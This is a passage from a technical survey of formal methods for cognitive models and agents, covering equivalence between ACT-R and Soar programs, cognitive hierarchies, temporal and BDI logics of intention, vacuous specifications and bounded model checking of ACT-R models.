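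The weakness arises because the frame represents probabilistic choice as nondeterminism. To fix it, one would give every transition a probability, with the probabilities of the transitions out of each state summing to 1 for each input, and let the guard functions return probabilities instead of 0 or 1. The probability of a run is then the product of the probabilities of its transitions, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end in it. Two cognitive models would be equivalent if, for every input, they gave each answer with the same probability. If some choices remained nondeterministic, for example those made by the environment, the probabilities would have to match for each way of resolving those choices.

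In practice the definition would also need a tolerance, because even 10,000 runs with old words estimate a rate like 0.735 only to within about one percentage point, and human data are far noisier.

Equal probabilities still would not show that two programs work in the same way. If the settings in the first row of the table are changed to *D*ₒ = 0.56, *D*ₙ = 0.15 and *g* = 0.4, the probability of saying "old" is again about 0.735 for old words and 0.34 for new ones, but the program is better at detecting old words and much worse at detecting new ones. This is possible because two observed rates are not enough to determine three unknown settings. An experimenter could tell the programs apart by rewarding people for saying "old", which should change *g* but not the detection rates.

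Time is easier to add, because transitions already carry a duration that the definition of response equivalence does not use. A timed definition would require the same answers after the same total time or, with probabilities, the same joint distribution of answers and times. The published embeddings would fail this definition because they give every transition a duration of 1, and a run that ends in a guess takes seven steps in the ACT-R version but four in the Soar version. These durations are only placeholders, so the failure has no psychological significance. A fair comparison would need realistic times for every rule firing, recall and decision cycle.

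Ragni and colleagues also mention process equivalence, which requires any part of one program's processing to be isomorphic to (structured exactly like) a part of the other's. They describe it in one sentence and don't define it formally. They note that the processes of their two versions differ slightly, and that architectures whose modules have different specifications in the frame cannot be process equivalent. This seems to rule out process equivalence in nearly every comparison between ACT-R and Soar, since one has five modules in the frame and the other three.

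An intermediate test would be more useful. One could choose a few steps that matter to the theory, here the arrival of the word, the decision to guess and the answer, and treat all other steps as internal. One would then look for a weak bisimulation, like the one that Langenfeld and colleagues outlined between two accounts of ACT-R. The ACT-R and Soar versions should pass this test. The coin tosser would fail because it must decide to guess before it can answer an old word. Choosing the visible steps requires a psychological judgement, but this test would make that judgement explicit.

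### Merging the parts of a robot's controller

Researchers at the University of New South Wales use a stricter equivalence for robots and have proved a general result about it. In *A Framework for Integrating Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Representations*, Clark, Hengst and colleagues describe a controller as a cognitive hierarchy and apply this to a real robot that builds towers of blocks while people interfere. Each node in the hierarchy has a belief state and a policy that maps the belief state to a set of actions. Sensing functions turn a lower node's beliefs into observations for a higher node, and task parameter functions turn a higher node's actions into instructions for a lower one. The lowest node, *N*₀, represents the external world.

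The framework does not restrict what happens inside a node. *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom in an example where a robot must reach a goal several rooms away. The lower node tracks the robot's position on a grid and learns by trial how to reach each door, although the wheels slip and 20% of moves go off to one side. The upper node is a logical planner that represents only rooms, doors and the goal. It must choose between a route with fewer doorways and a route that covers less distance. The better route depends on how hard it is to steer through a doorway, so the lower node sends the planner the costs it has learned.

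Rajaratnam, Hengst and colleagues, in *Composability in Cognitive Hierarchies*, call two hierarchies behaviour equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they send the same commands to *N*₀ at every update. An update consists of a sensing pass up the hierarchy and an action pass down it. This is much more demanding than response equivalence, since a controller that issues the right commands one update late is not equivalent to the original. The definition has no obvious place for randomness, because the rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions are ordinary functions, though a belief state may well contain probabilities.

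They then define two ways of merging a pair of nodes. Parallel composition applies when neither node lies above the other. The merged node's belief state is a pair, with one part from each original node, and the two parts update independently. Sequential composition applies when one node lies above the other with no third node between them. The merged node must reproduce the communication between the two by updating the lower part first, using the result to update the upper part, and letting the upper part's actions select the lower part's policy.

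Rajaratnam and colleagues outline proofs by induction that both kinds of merger preserve behaviour equivalence. A merged hierarchy is still a hierarchy, so merging can be repeated until only one node is left above *N*₀. Every hierarchy is therefore behaviour equivalent to one of this form, and the number of nodes does not affect what a robot can do.

Designers still have good reasons to keep nodes separate: they can use existing tools for each node, and they may save a great deal of computation. In the navigation example, the lower node has 550 possible belief states (5 rooms with 110 grid positions each) and the upper node has 40. A search through all combinations would cover 22,000 states, while separate searches would cover 590. Rajaratnam and colleagues expect a controller to split in this way if its belief state divides into parts that can be updated independently or in sequence, but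 they have no automatic method for finding the split.

The result should also make psychologists cautious about ACT-R, whose division into modules is a claim about the mind. If a similar theorem held for ACT-R, the sequence of a person's actions could never confirm that division, but the timing of the actions could. Every rule firing and every recall in ACT-R takes time, whereas a merged node does all its work within one update, so a merged version would have to reproduce these delays as well.

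The merging theorems apply to the two-pass update. Hengst and colleagues replaced the two passes with five, which predict the next state, correct the prediction, learn how the world changes, pass costs upwards and choose actions. The theorems do not carry over to the newer version without further proof.

### Architectures as blueprints

Response equivalence and behaviour equivalence apply to individual programs or controllers. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) aims to compare whole architectures, which it treats as blueprints that many different agents can follow.

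They explain the idea with two doctors who follow the same routine: ask about symptoms, decide on a treatment, give it and see what happens. A treatment starts to fail more often than expected. One doctor can conclude that two diseases with similar symptoms are involved, and explain each separately. The other can only lower the treatment's estimated success rate, say from 80% to 60%. The doctors share a workflow but differ in what they can do with their knowledge.

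The reverse can happen too. Two robots find their way to a café every day and correct their estimates of travel time by the same rule. One handles traffic, weather and time of day as a single block, while the other handles them separately and, after a bad prediction, corrects only the part responsible.

An architecture in this framework is a triple of syntax, knowledge and constraints. Syntax is the workflow, that is, the components and how they connect. Knowledge covers the kinds of knowledge an agent may have and the operations it may perform on them. Constraints link these two layers and add laws that an agent must obey to count as an instance of the architecture. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, one law is that learning must aim at consistent estimates of future reward, meaning that the value of a situation should equal the expected next reward plus the discounted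 value of what follows.

The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies objects connected by arrows that one can join end to end. Arbib had already applied it to simpler machines in the 1970s. In the syntax of reinforcement learning, the objects are kinds of data: states *S*, actions *A*, experiences *E* and learned parameters Θ. The arrows are three components, where ⊗ means "together with":

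- Policy: *S* ⊗ Θ → *A*
- Interaction with the environment: *S* ⊗ *A* → *E*
- Update: Θ ⊗ *E* → Θ

An agent is an interpretation of the architecture. It assigns a set to every object and a function or random process to every arrow, preserving how the arrows compose. It does the same for the knowledge layer, and the result must satisfy the constraints. In tabular Q-learning, the simplest case, Θ becomes a table with one number for each state-action pair. The policy picks the action with the highest number for the current state, and an update changes one cell.

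De los Riscos and colleagues check that this agent satisfies the definition. One condition is that syntax and knowledge agree:

*R*(Update(θ, *e*)) = Upd(*R*(θ), *e*)

Here *R* maps the parameters θ to the estimated values, *e* is an experience, and Upd is the update in the knowledge layer. Updating the parameters and then reading off the values must therefore give the same result as reading off the values and then updating them. This holds trivially for a table, because its parameters are the values.

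The equation generally fails if a neural network replaces the table, because changing the network's weights to correct one value also shifts others, while the update in the knowledge layer changes only one. Under the strict definition, a neural Q-learner is therefore not an agent of the reinforcement learning architecture, even though de los Riscos and colleagues mention neural agents among those it should cover. They acknowledge the limitation and leave a weaker, approximate condition for later. This is a large gap for a framework meant to compare candidates for general intelligence, since so many current systems use neural networks.

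Architectures can be compared by defining translations between them. A translation from architecture *A* to architecture *B* maps *A*'s components and kinds of knowledge to *B*'s. Any agent built for *B* then yields a candidate agent for *A*, in which each part of *A* uses the *B* agent's implementation of the corresponding part of *B*. The candidate may break *A*'s constraints, so translations that always yield valid agents form a special class.

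The paper describes four architectures in these terms: reinforcement learning, a causal variant of it, schema-based learning, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment. It does not describe ACT-R or Soar. The descriptions show that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps everything the agent learns in one store, while the causal variant keeps knowledge about causes separate from what the agent has learned about choosing actions. Schema-based learning has many small units of knowledge that the agent can create, combine and revise separately.

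So far the framework is mainly a language for such descriptions. An appendix lists theorems, including that equivalent architectures have equivalent classes of agents and that reinforcement learning is strictly contained in its causal variant. De los Riscos and colleagues leave the proofs to future work. At least one theorem will need rewording, because it takes agents from *A* to *B*, while the main text defines the map from *B* to *A*. They stand by the ideas in their formal treatment of properties, which is meant to establish what an architecture or agent guarantees, but they mark the treatment itself as deprecated and due for revision. A companion paper on one of the four architectures, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026), also calls its definition of an agent preliminary.

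### A consensus in prose

The best-known attempt to state what architectures have in common uses no formal definitions. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed it in 2017 as a "standard model of the mind", and it is now called the Common Model of Cognition. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, describe it as an evolving consensus about what an architecture for humanlike cognition must contain. A central working memory connects a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for facts, and modules for perception and movement. Sixteen assumptions describe how these parts work. For example, processing is parallel within and between modules, but behaviour is sequential, with one decision about every 50 milliseconds in humans. Another assumption is that planning comes from many of these decision cycles rather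 than from a separate module.

The Common Model is deliberately incomplete. It includes only what its supporters agree is necessary, and it need not be implementable. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium* page warned readers not to take an omission as a denial, because omissions often mark points on which researchers have yet to agree. In the general cognitive architecture, by contrast, any program that depends on a missing part has no translation.

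A prose comparison can also easily cover features that the formal embeddings omit. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent needs to reason about its own thinking, and in doing so compares ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma. In Soar and Sigma, an agent can use a substate to try out imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. ACT-R has no such mechanism, so its programmers reserve certain slots in chunks to mark a situation as hypothetical. Soar also has a separate episodic memory, whereas ACT-R and Sigma have a single declarative memory that serves some of the same functions. This comparison is probably more informative than the published embeddings of ACT-R and Soar for choosing an architecture for an agent that plans.

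But we cannot use the Common Model to determine whether two programs are equivalent. Laird and colleagues state that it does not specify mechanisms or implementations. It therefore does not define a transition system, so there are no runs to compare. Researchers have built verification tools on it, but they had to supply the missing definitions themselves. For example, the Common Model specifies that procedural memory selects a single action on each cycle, but not how to choose between two matching rules. Under the faulty addition rules, that choice determines the answer to 0 + 1.

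## Stating what the agent must and must not do

A transition system determines which runs an agent can have, but not which of those runs are correct. The run in which the faulty addition rules answer 0 to 0 + 1 is a legal path through the states, and it is an error only because we want the answer to equal the sum. Checking that two programs are equivalent wouldn't reveal the error, because both could answer 0. We therefore have to specify separately what the runs should look like.

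For addition, one condition on the final state is enough. An agent that acts over a period also needs requirements about order and time. Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to "get parcels upstairs and cope if the way is blocked". To make this checkable, the hospital must choose facts that are definitely true or false in each state, say when they must hold, and decide whether the requirement covers every run or only asks that a suitable run exist. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about runs, takes care of timing and coverage. Choosing the facts remains a matter of judgement. (Is the lift blocked if somebody stands in the doorway for two seconds?)

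### Temporal operators on one run

The robot can go upstairs by lift or by ramp. Here is one of its runs:

| Moment | Place | Lift | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lobby | clear | on board |
| 1 | lift door | blocked | on board |
| 2 | ramp | blocked | on board |
| 3 | upstairs room | blocked | on board |
| 4 and ever after | upstairs room | blocked | delivered |

Four operators build statements about such a run out of facts about its states:

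- X *p* (next *p*) is true at a moment if *p* is true at the following one. "X on the ramp" is false at moment 0 and true at moment 1.
- F *p* (eventually *p*) is true if *p* is true now or at some later moment. "F delivered" is true at moment 0.
- G *p* (always *p*) is true if *p* is true now and at every later moment. "G blocked" is false at moment 0 and true from moment 1 on.
- *p* U *q* (*p* until *q*) is true if *q* is true now or later and *p* is true at every moment before that. "On board U delivered" is true at moment 0.

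Operators can be nested. For example, G (blocked → F delivered) requires that whenever the lift is blocked, delivery eventually follows. In Mili and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi rule, an agent that removes a disk must place it before doing anything else. The rule can be written as G (remove → X (no other action U place)).

Some logics use a weak "until", which is also true if *p* stays true forever and *q* never happens. In this weak sense, a robot satisfies "on board until delivered" even if it carries the parcel forever.

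These operators describe a single run, but at moment 1 the robot could also have waited at the lift. Branching-time logics therefore describe the whole tree of possible futures. A statement is inevitable if it is true on every path from the present moment, and optional if it is true on at least one. At the lift door, "F delivered" is optional, and it is inevitable only if no path lets the robot wait for ever.

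### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never enters the operating theatre. If a run violates it, some finite opening stretch already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Invariants are the simplest safety properties because one can check them state by state. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot makes its delivery. No finite opening stretch of a run violates it, since the robot might still deliver later.

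Testing can therefore reveal a safety violation but never a liveness violation, however long the test lasts. To find a liveness violation in a finite transition system, an analyst can search for a reachable loop in which the robot never delivers.

A specification usually needs both safety and liveness properties. A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies the safety property above, and one that takes a short cut through the theatre may satisfy the liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the parcel must arrive within ten minutes, a violation can be observed as soon as the ten minutes have passed. Only a formal account that includes a clock can express such a deadline.

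Liveness properties often fail merely because the formal account leaves something unspecified. If it leaves open when an obstacle goes away, for example, it includes runs in which both routes stay blocked forever. The usual remedy is to add an assumption, here that some route is clear infinitely often, so that the property becomes (G F clear) → F delivered. The proof then does not apply to a building in which the assumption is false.

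### Outward behaviour and internal states

All these requirements concern what an observer could record. Requirements can also apply to the agent's internal states, for instance that it never intends to use a lift it believes to be broken.

Sharpanskykh and Treur (2008), in *Formal modeling and analysis of cognitive agent behavior*, present an automated procedure that turns an outward description of an agent into an internal one. The outward description specifies temporal relations between the agent's inputs and outputs, and these relations can be fairly complex. The internal description specifies direct causal relations between the agent's internal states, in a format simple enough to execute. Sharpanskykh and Treur note that one can use the internal description to simulate the agent in different circumstances and automatically check the consequences of its behaviour.

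Suppose the outward requirement is that the robot turns towards the ramp at the junction if it has seen the lift blocked at any time since leaving the depot. It may have seen the blockage hundreds of steps earlier. An internal version of the requirement adds a memory state *m* and three rules, each linking one moment to the next. Seeing the blockage switches *m* on, *m* stays on until the robot returns to the depot, and the robot turns towards the ramp if *m* is on when it reaches the junction. These rules define a transition system.

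The outward requirement doesn't determine *m*, since a robot that crosses the lift off its map behaves in the same way. The requirement alone therefore doesn't justify calling *m* the belief that the lift is blocked. A proof about *m* covers the agent built from the three rules. To apply it to an existing robot, somebody must find a state in the robot's program that plays the same role as *m*.

Some requirements can't be checked from an agent's inputs and outputs alone. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for agents that run telecommunications networks, and distinguishes behavioural from cognitive properties. Behavioural properties, such as safety and performance, depend only on observed inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties, such as following ethical or legal rules and pursuing a goal, depend on what the agent knows and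 how it reasons. For example, one robot may stay out of the operating theatre because it has a rule against entering, and another because its map omits the room. They produce the same runs until someone adds the room to the map, after which the second robot may go in.

Sifakis and colleagues conclude that deciding whether an agent has a cognitive property requires access to its stored knowledge and to how it handles intentions. They consider the specification of such properties poorly understood. That seems fair for ethical conduct, but logicians have had precise proposals for beliefs, goals and intentions since around 1990.

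### Intention as a goal that persists

The proposals start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that intentions are a separate kind of mental state, not reducible to beliefs and desires. An agent doesn't have time to keep working out the best plan, so it settles on a plan and resists reconsidering it. The agent gives up an intention only when it has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has given up the further intention it served.

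Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned this into logic by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, restate their definition in slightly simplified form. Bel φ means that φ is true in every course of events the agent considers possible. Pref φ means that φ is true in every course of events the agent prefers, and it must choose these from among those it considers possible. Intention then takes three steps:

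AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ))

Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F (the agent performs some action after which φ is true)

The robot has an achievement goal that the parcel be upstairs if it prefers that the parcel get there eventually and believes that the parcel isn't there yet. The goal is persistent if the robot keeps it until it believes either that the parcel has arrived or that the parcel never will. The persistent goal is an intention if the robot also believes that some action of its own will get the parcel upstairs.

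The original definition of a persistent goal also allows the agent to drop the goal under a further, unspecified condition. Without this condition, a robot that has set off to fetch a key card would have to carry on after somebody else opened the door. But Meyer and colleagues remark that including it makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases.

Later writers objected to almost every part of the definition. Because the agent must choose its preferred courses of events from those it considers possible, it "prefers" everything it believes, including that the lift is broken. Sadek proposed that the preferred and believed courses need only overlap, which only stops an agent from preferring what it believes is false. Herzig and Longin noticed that an agent can drop a goal only once it believes it has succeeded. A robot that sends a message and knows it will never learn whether the message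 arrived could therefore have a goal it can never drop. They redefined the goal as coming to believe φ. Sadek and Bretier pointed out that the robot need not take the last step itself, since it may succeed by handing the parcel to a nurse who takes it upstairs. They also considered a stronger definition, in which the agent is committed to every action it believes would achieve the goal. Critics replied that this could oblige someone to steal a car to get to Paris during a train strike.

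The definition of persistence also makes checking harder. Whether the robot currently has a persistent goal depends on what it will do later, so inspecting its present state cannot settle the question.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions as trees

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) followed Bratman more closely and treated intention as basic. Their logic has three operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, and each refers to a set of possible worlds. A world is a tree of possible futures with a single past. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all its belief worlds, and goals and intentions are defined in the same way.

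This arrangement separates what the robot doesn't know from what it can choose. If the robot doesn't know whether the lift works, it has one belief world with a working lift and another with a broken one. Within each world, the branches are the robot's options: take the lift, take the ramp or stay put. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, in which chance nodes correspond to different worlds and decision nodes to branches within one world.

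They then require that each belief world contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut off, and that each goal world contain an intention world in the same way. The robot's goal worlds might leave out staying put, and its intention worlds might keep only the ramp. The robot can therefore have a goal only if it believes the goal is an option, though it need not believe it will succeed.

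Further axioms link intention to action. If the agent intends to do a basic action now, it attempts the action, which may fail. The logic records success and failure separately because a failed attempt also changes the world. Another axiom rules out procrastination by requiring the agent to eventually drop every intention, fulfilled or not.

### Three kinds of commitment and a blocked route

None of these axioms specifies how long an intention should last. Rao and Georgeff offer three answers, each expressed as a formula using the weak "until". In these formulas, *I* stands for INTEND(inevitable F φ), the intention that φ come about whichever branch the future takes.

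Blind: *I* → inevitable (*I* U BEL φ)

Single-minded: *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(optional F φ)))

Open-minded: *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(optional F φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also stop when it no longer believes success possible, and an open-minded agent when success is no longer its goal. Suppose the robot intends to get the parcel upstairs and finds the lift blocked:

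| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp is still open | keeps the intention | keeps it | keeps it while delivery is its goal |
| The robot finds the ramp blocked too | keeps it, and must go on believing that a way exists | drops it | drops it |
| The ramp is open, but the ward cancels the order | keeps it | keeps it | may drop it |

The second row follows from the formulas and the nesting of worlds. An agent that intends φ to come about must believe that φ is an option. A single-minded or open-minded robot that stops believing this must drop the intention. A blind robot must not drop it, so it can satisfy the axioms only by never accepting that both routes are closed. A real robot that registered both blockages and kept trying would violate the axioms.

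The table treats delivery as the intended end. The robot may also intend to ride the lift as a means to that end. If it is single-minded about the means, it drops that intention at the first blockage. Rao and Georgeff find a mixed strategy particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This is probably closest to what a hospital would want.

They prove that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe it has succeeded. The weak "until" allows two outcomes: the agent comes to believe φ, or it keeps the intention forever. The axiom against procrastination rules out the second. If the agent's beliefs are also always true, φ really happens. In a building with both routes bricked up, a blindly committed robot with true beliefs therefore cannot intend to deliver its parcel and satisfy all the axioms, because the theorem would then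 imply that it delivers the parcel. The theorem describes agents that meet very strong conditions, and showing that a given robot meets them is harder than proving the theorem.

Rao and Georgeff admit that these results are less useful than one would like. The proofs never use the link from intention to action, so the conclusion holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. For the single-minded agent, the theorem assumes that it keeps believing the option is open until it succeeds, which no agent can ensure. They prove another version for agents that perform only intended actions and keep their beliefs about the goal while doing so. These assumptions are reasonable when nothing unexpected happens, but not when a route is unexpectedly blocked.

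The formulas avoid an old puzzle in which a rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell, is confident of success, concludes that she will be safe, and therefore drops the intention. In the branching logic, believing that φ will be true on some path is no reason to drop the intention to achieve φ.

### Known side effects

An agent that intends φ and believes that φ leads to ψ need not intend ψ. For example, someone who goes to the dentist expecting pain does not intend the pain. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side-effect or package-deal problem in their lecture slides. The distinction matters because intentions guide further action. Suppose the robot knows that its motor wakes a patient whenever it uses the ramp. If it intended to wake the patient but found the patient already awake, it would have failed at something and might look for another patient to disturb.

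Cohen and Levesque's definition blocks the inference from φ to ψ in general. But Rao and Georgeff object that it does so only if the agent at some point stops believing that φ and ψ are connected. If the robot always believes that using the ramp makes noise, then every course of events it can prefer that includes using the ramp also includes noise.

In their own logic, the inference fails no matter how firm the belief is. Every belief world must contain a goal world, but there may be extra goal worlds that match no belief world, and likewise extra intention worlds. If the ramp is silent in one of these extra intention worlds, the robot doesn't intend the noise. This is the right answer for an odd reason, since the robot avoids the unwanted intention because its intention worlds include a situation it believes is impossible. The robot can still use its belief about the noise in planning, for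 instance by slowing down outside the patient's door.

The principle concerns what the agent is committed to and does not permit the agent to cause harm. If the hospital wants patients to sleep, it should state that as a requirement on outward behaviour.

### Believing too much

In both logics, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. Logical truths are true in every world, so the agent believes all of them, along with every consequence of its other beliefs. So a child who knows how to count would already believe that 3 + 2 = 5 and would have no reason to count on from 3.

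Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem, which logicians call logical omniscience. They mention a weaker semantics that would partly relieve it, but keep the traditional one. The idealisation suits a program that contains a complete reasoner for a restricted language, but misdescribes one that only looks up facts in a list. If the robot runs the latter kind of program, a proof that relies on the idealisation could wrongly show that the robot reaches a conclusion it never draws.

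### Worlds that no program contains

The belief worlds themselves are harder to defend, because a running program has variables, queues and stacks but no set of such worlds that one could inspect. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model, and argues that only grounded theories can express properties of real systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, had themselves observed that theories and implementations of rational agents had developed with little or no connection.

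The reply is to define the mental states in terms of the program's states. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Wooldridge had already built temporal logics of belief on the execution histories of multi-agent systems. Fisher takes a more direct approach in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, where the temporal description is itself the program.

Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI Properties of Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, defined the three attitudes for AgentSpeak(L), a small BDI language that Rao designed. An agent believes what is in its belief base. It intends a goal if the goal appears in one of its stacks of partly executed plans. It desires a goal if it intends the goal or if the goal is still waiting for a plan. They then used the language's operational semantics to prove which of nine principles about how the attitudes should relate hold in AgentSpeak(L).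 Rao and Georgeff had drawn these principles from Bratman.

Some properties of an agent follow almost directly from the definitions. Every intended goal counts as desired, so an agent always desires what it intends. It can desire something before intending it, because a new goal has to wait for a plan. The definitions don't guarantee other features of the logic, such as consistent goals. Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent, but the AgentSpeak(L) interpreter doesn't compare a new goal with the old ones, so an agent can try to have a door open and shut at the same time unless the programmer prevents it.

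Grounding also removes logical omniscience here, since the belief base contains only what somebody or something put there. As a result, "believes" now means little more than "has stored". This trade-off seems worthwhile for checking programs, because "the robot believes the lift is blocked" becomes a fact about a state, like any other in a temporal formula.

The persistence of intentions is the most awkward part to ground. According to Meyer and colleagues, Hindriks and others found that the agent language GOAL matches Cohen and Levesque's logic almost perfectly, except that GOAL cannot express this persistence. KARO, a logic of action that Meyer and colleagues also describe, represents a commitment as an entry on an agenda, with explicit actions for adding and removing entries. An agent cannot remove an action from the agenda while it knows that it can perform the action and that the result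 is one of its goals. One can check this condition in the present state, without looking into an infinite future.

### A logic with a checking procedure

Rao and Georgeff left open whether their axioms suffice to prove everything that is true in all their models. Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, presents a logic of belief, preference, intention and branching time that aims at this and adds a procedure for model checking, an automatic search for violations of a stated property. The main axiom about intention is

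I φ → (P φ ∧ B ¬φ ∧ B EF φ)

where EF φ means that φ is true at some point on some path. An agent that intends φ prefers φ, believes that φ is not yet true, and believes that it is still possible. For preference and intention, Cao replaces possible worlds with a list, for each state, of the propositions the agent prefers or intends. So an agent need not intend all the consequences of what it intends. Belief keeps the traditional semantics and its omniscience. Side effects are only partly under control, because an agent that believes φ and ψ to be equivalent must intend both or neither. If the robot believes that the patient wakes exactly when it uses the ramp, it intends the waking after all.

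The checking procedure labels every state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the innermost part. For B EF delivered, it first labels the states in which the parcel is delivered. It then works backwards to label every state from which one of those states can be reached. Finally, it selects the states whose belief alternatives all have this second label. The procedure always terminates if there are finitely many states.

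The proof system needs some repair. One printed axiom is

(ψ ↔ (φ ∧ EX ψ)) → (ψ → EG φ)

where EX means "in some next state" and EG "at every point on some path". Let ψ be "switched on" and φ be "moving", and suppose the robot is moving now but from the next moment on stands still with its power on. The left side is true now, yet the robot does not move for ever. The axiom for "until" has the same fault. Both are sound as rules of inference, where the equivalence must be provable and so true in every state. The completeness theorem can also hold only for finite sets of premises. "Delivery is inevitable", "not delivered now", "not delivered after one step" and so on for ever contradict each other, but any finite selection of them is consistent, so no finite proof reaches the contradiction. The checking procedure doesn't depend on the proof system, so these faults leave it intact.

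The procedure needs the agent's belief alternatives and its lists of preferences and intentions as input, and someone still has to derive these from a program. The axioms also don't specify how long an intention lasts, so a user who wants a single-minded agent has to state this as a property to check.

### How a specification goes wrong

An analysis can report that a property holds when the property doesn't express the wish. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to use the ramp whenever the lift is blocked, and an engineer writes

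F (blocked → on the ramp)

This formula is true of any run in which the lift is clear at even one moment, because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula reads naturally as "eventually, if the lift is blocked, the robot takes the ramp". In the run above, the lift is clear at moment 0, so the run satisfies the formula before the robot has done anything. It would still do so if the robot then waited at the lift door forever. Logicians call a property vacuous if it is true for such an irrelevant reason. The engineer should have written G (blocked → F on the ramp).

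The corrected formula can still hold vacuously. If the formal account of the building has no run where the lift gets blocked, every robot passes, so it is worth checking separately that the lift can get blocked. Another test is to replace the formula's conclusion with "false". If G (blocked → false) also holds, the original result is no evidence of how the robot responds to a blockage.

Properties of rational agency are especially easy to satisfy vacuously, because nearly all of them have the form "if the agent intends φ, then ...". An agent that never intends anything satisfies all three commitment formulas. Cao's example of a model that satisfies the axioms is an agent with no intentions. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no run satisfies them, so every statement about the runs that do is true. Someone who assumed that a blind robot has true beliefs, intends to deliver a parcel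 and has two bricked-up routes could prove both that it delivers the parcel and that it doesn't.

Some mistakes produce a meaningful property that isn't the one intended. Writing "optional" instead of "inevitable" requires only that delivery be possible, and a weak "until" lets the robot keep the parcel forever. If the property requires only that the robot eventually believe it has delivered the parcel, the robot can satisfy it by leaving the parcel in the wrong room without noticing the mistake.

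## Checking ACT-R models for defects

Specifying what a hospital's delivery robot should do requires knowing the hospital, but some requirements on a cognitive model need much less knowledge of the task. For example, a simulation of people in a psychology experiment shouldn't freeze halfway through a puzzle, because people rarely do. In 2018, Langenfeld and colleagues defined three such properties for ACT-R and used an automatic solver to check them on their cognitive model of spatial reasoning.

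### Getting stuck, storing the wrong thing and running late

A deadlock is a reachable cognitive state in which no rule can fire, even though the cognitive model has not reached a final state. The modeller lists the final states, such as having given an answer, because stopping there is not a defect. A cognitive model is deadlock-free if none of its runs ends in a deadlock.

Memory correctness means that the rules have stored what the theory predicts. The modeller supplies a sequence of inputs and the set of chunks that should result. In every run with those inputs, the stored chunks must be exactly that set, so missing and surplus chunks both count as errors.

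To check timing feasibility, the modeller names two events and a time limit. The property holds if at least one run can get from the first event to the second within the limit for some values of two settings: the decay rate, which determines how fast a chunk's activation falls, and the retrieval threshold, the activation below which recall fails. This is a much weaker property than the other two, which apply to every run.

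In the spatial reasoning task, the premise "*a* is to the left of *b*" makes the cognitive model store *a* in position 1 and *b* in position 2. If the next premise is "*c* is to the right of *b*", the model should recall this arrangement and add a chunk with *b* in position 2 and *c* in position 3. Two rules process the first premise and eight process the second, because the correct action depends on the wording and on where the shared object is.

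Two of the eight rules handle "*c* is to the right of *b*", one for *b* in position 1 and one for *b* in position 2. The mistyped variable described earlier would make the first rule look for *b* in position 2 as well. If *b* is in position 1, no rule can then fire and the model deadlocks. If *b* is in position 2, both rules match, and the mistyped one stores a wrong arrangement. Langenfeld and colleagues say the deadlock occurs after "*a* is to the left of *b*", but that premise puts *b* in position 2, where the correct rule can still fire.

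### One formula for all short runs

The method is bounded model checking, which turns the question "can something go wrong within *n* steps?" into a logical formula. The formula contains *n* + 1 copies of every variable, one for the start of a run and one for after each step. In the addition rules, for example, the variable total becomes total₀, total₁ and so on. One part of the formula describes the start state, another defines which steps the rules allow between consecutive copies, and the last describes the fault.

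A constraint solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. For the sum 0 + 1, one could start with total₀ = 0 and counted₀ = 0, allow one step, and require counted₁ = 1 and total₁ ≠ 1. The solver would return the run in which the count goes up before the total. If no values fit, no run of that length has the fault.

To find deadlocks, Langenfeld and colleagues add a variable that records which rule fired at each step, using 0 if none did. They then check whether the variable can be 0 at step *n*.

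The difficult part is the description of a step. Let *P*₁ be the precondition of the first rule and *A*₁ its effect on the next state, and likewise for the other rules. The paper describes a step as

(*P*₁ ⇒ *A*₁) ∨ (*P*₂ ⇒ *A*₂) ∨ …

An implication with a false condition is true, so the whole formula is true whenever any one rule cannot fire, whatever the next state is. Among the addition rules, raising the total requires *counted* to differ from *target* and answering requires them to be equal, so one of the two preconditions is always false. The formula would therefore allow *total* to jump from 3 to 17. A solver using it would report deadlocks and wrong memories in almost every cognitive model.

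The usual description of a step joins each precondition to its effect with "and":

(*P*₁ ∧ *A*₁) ∨ (*P*₂ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ …

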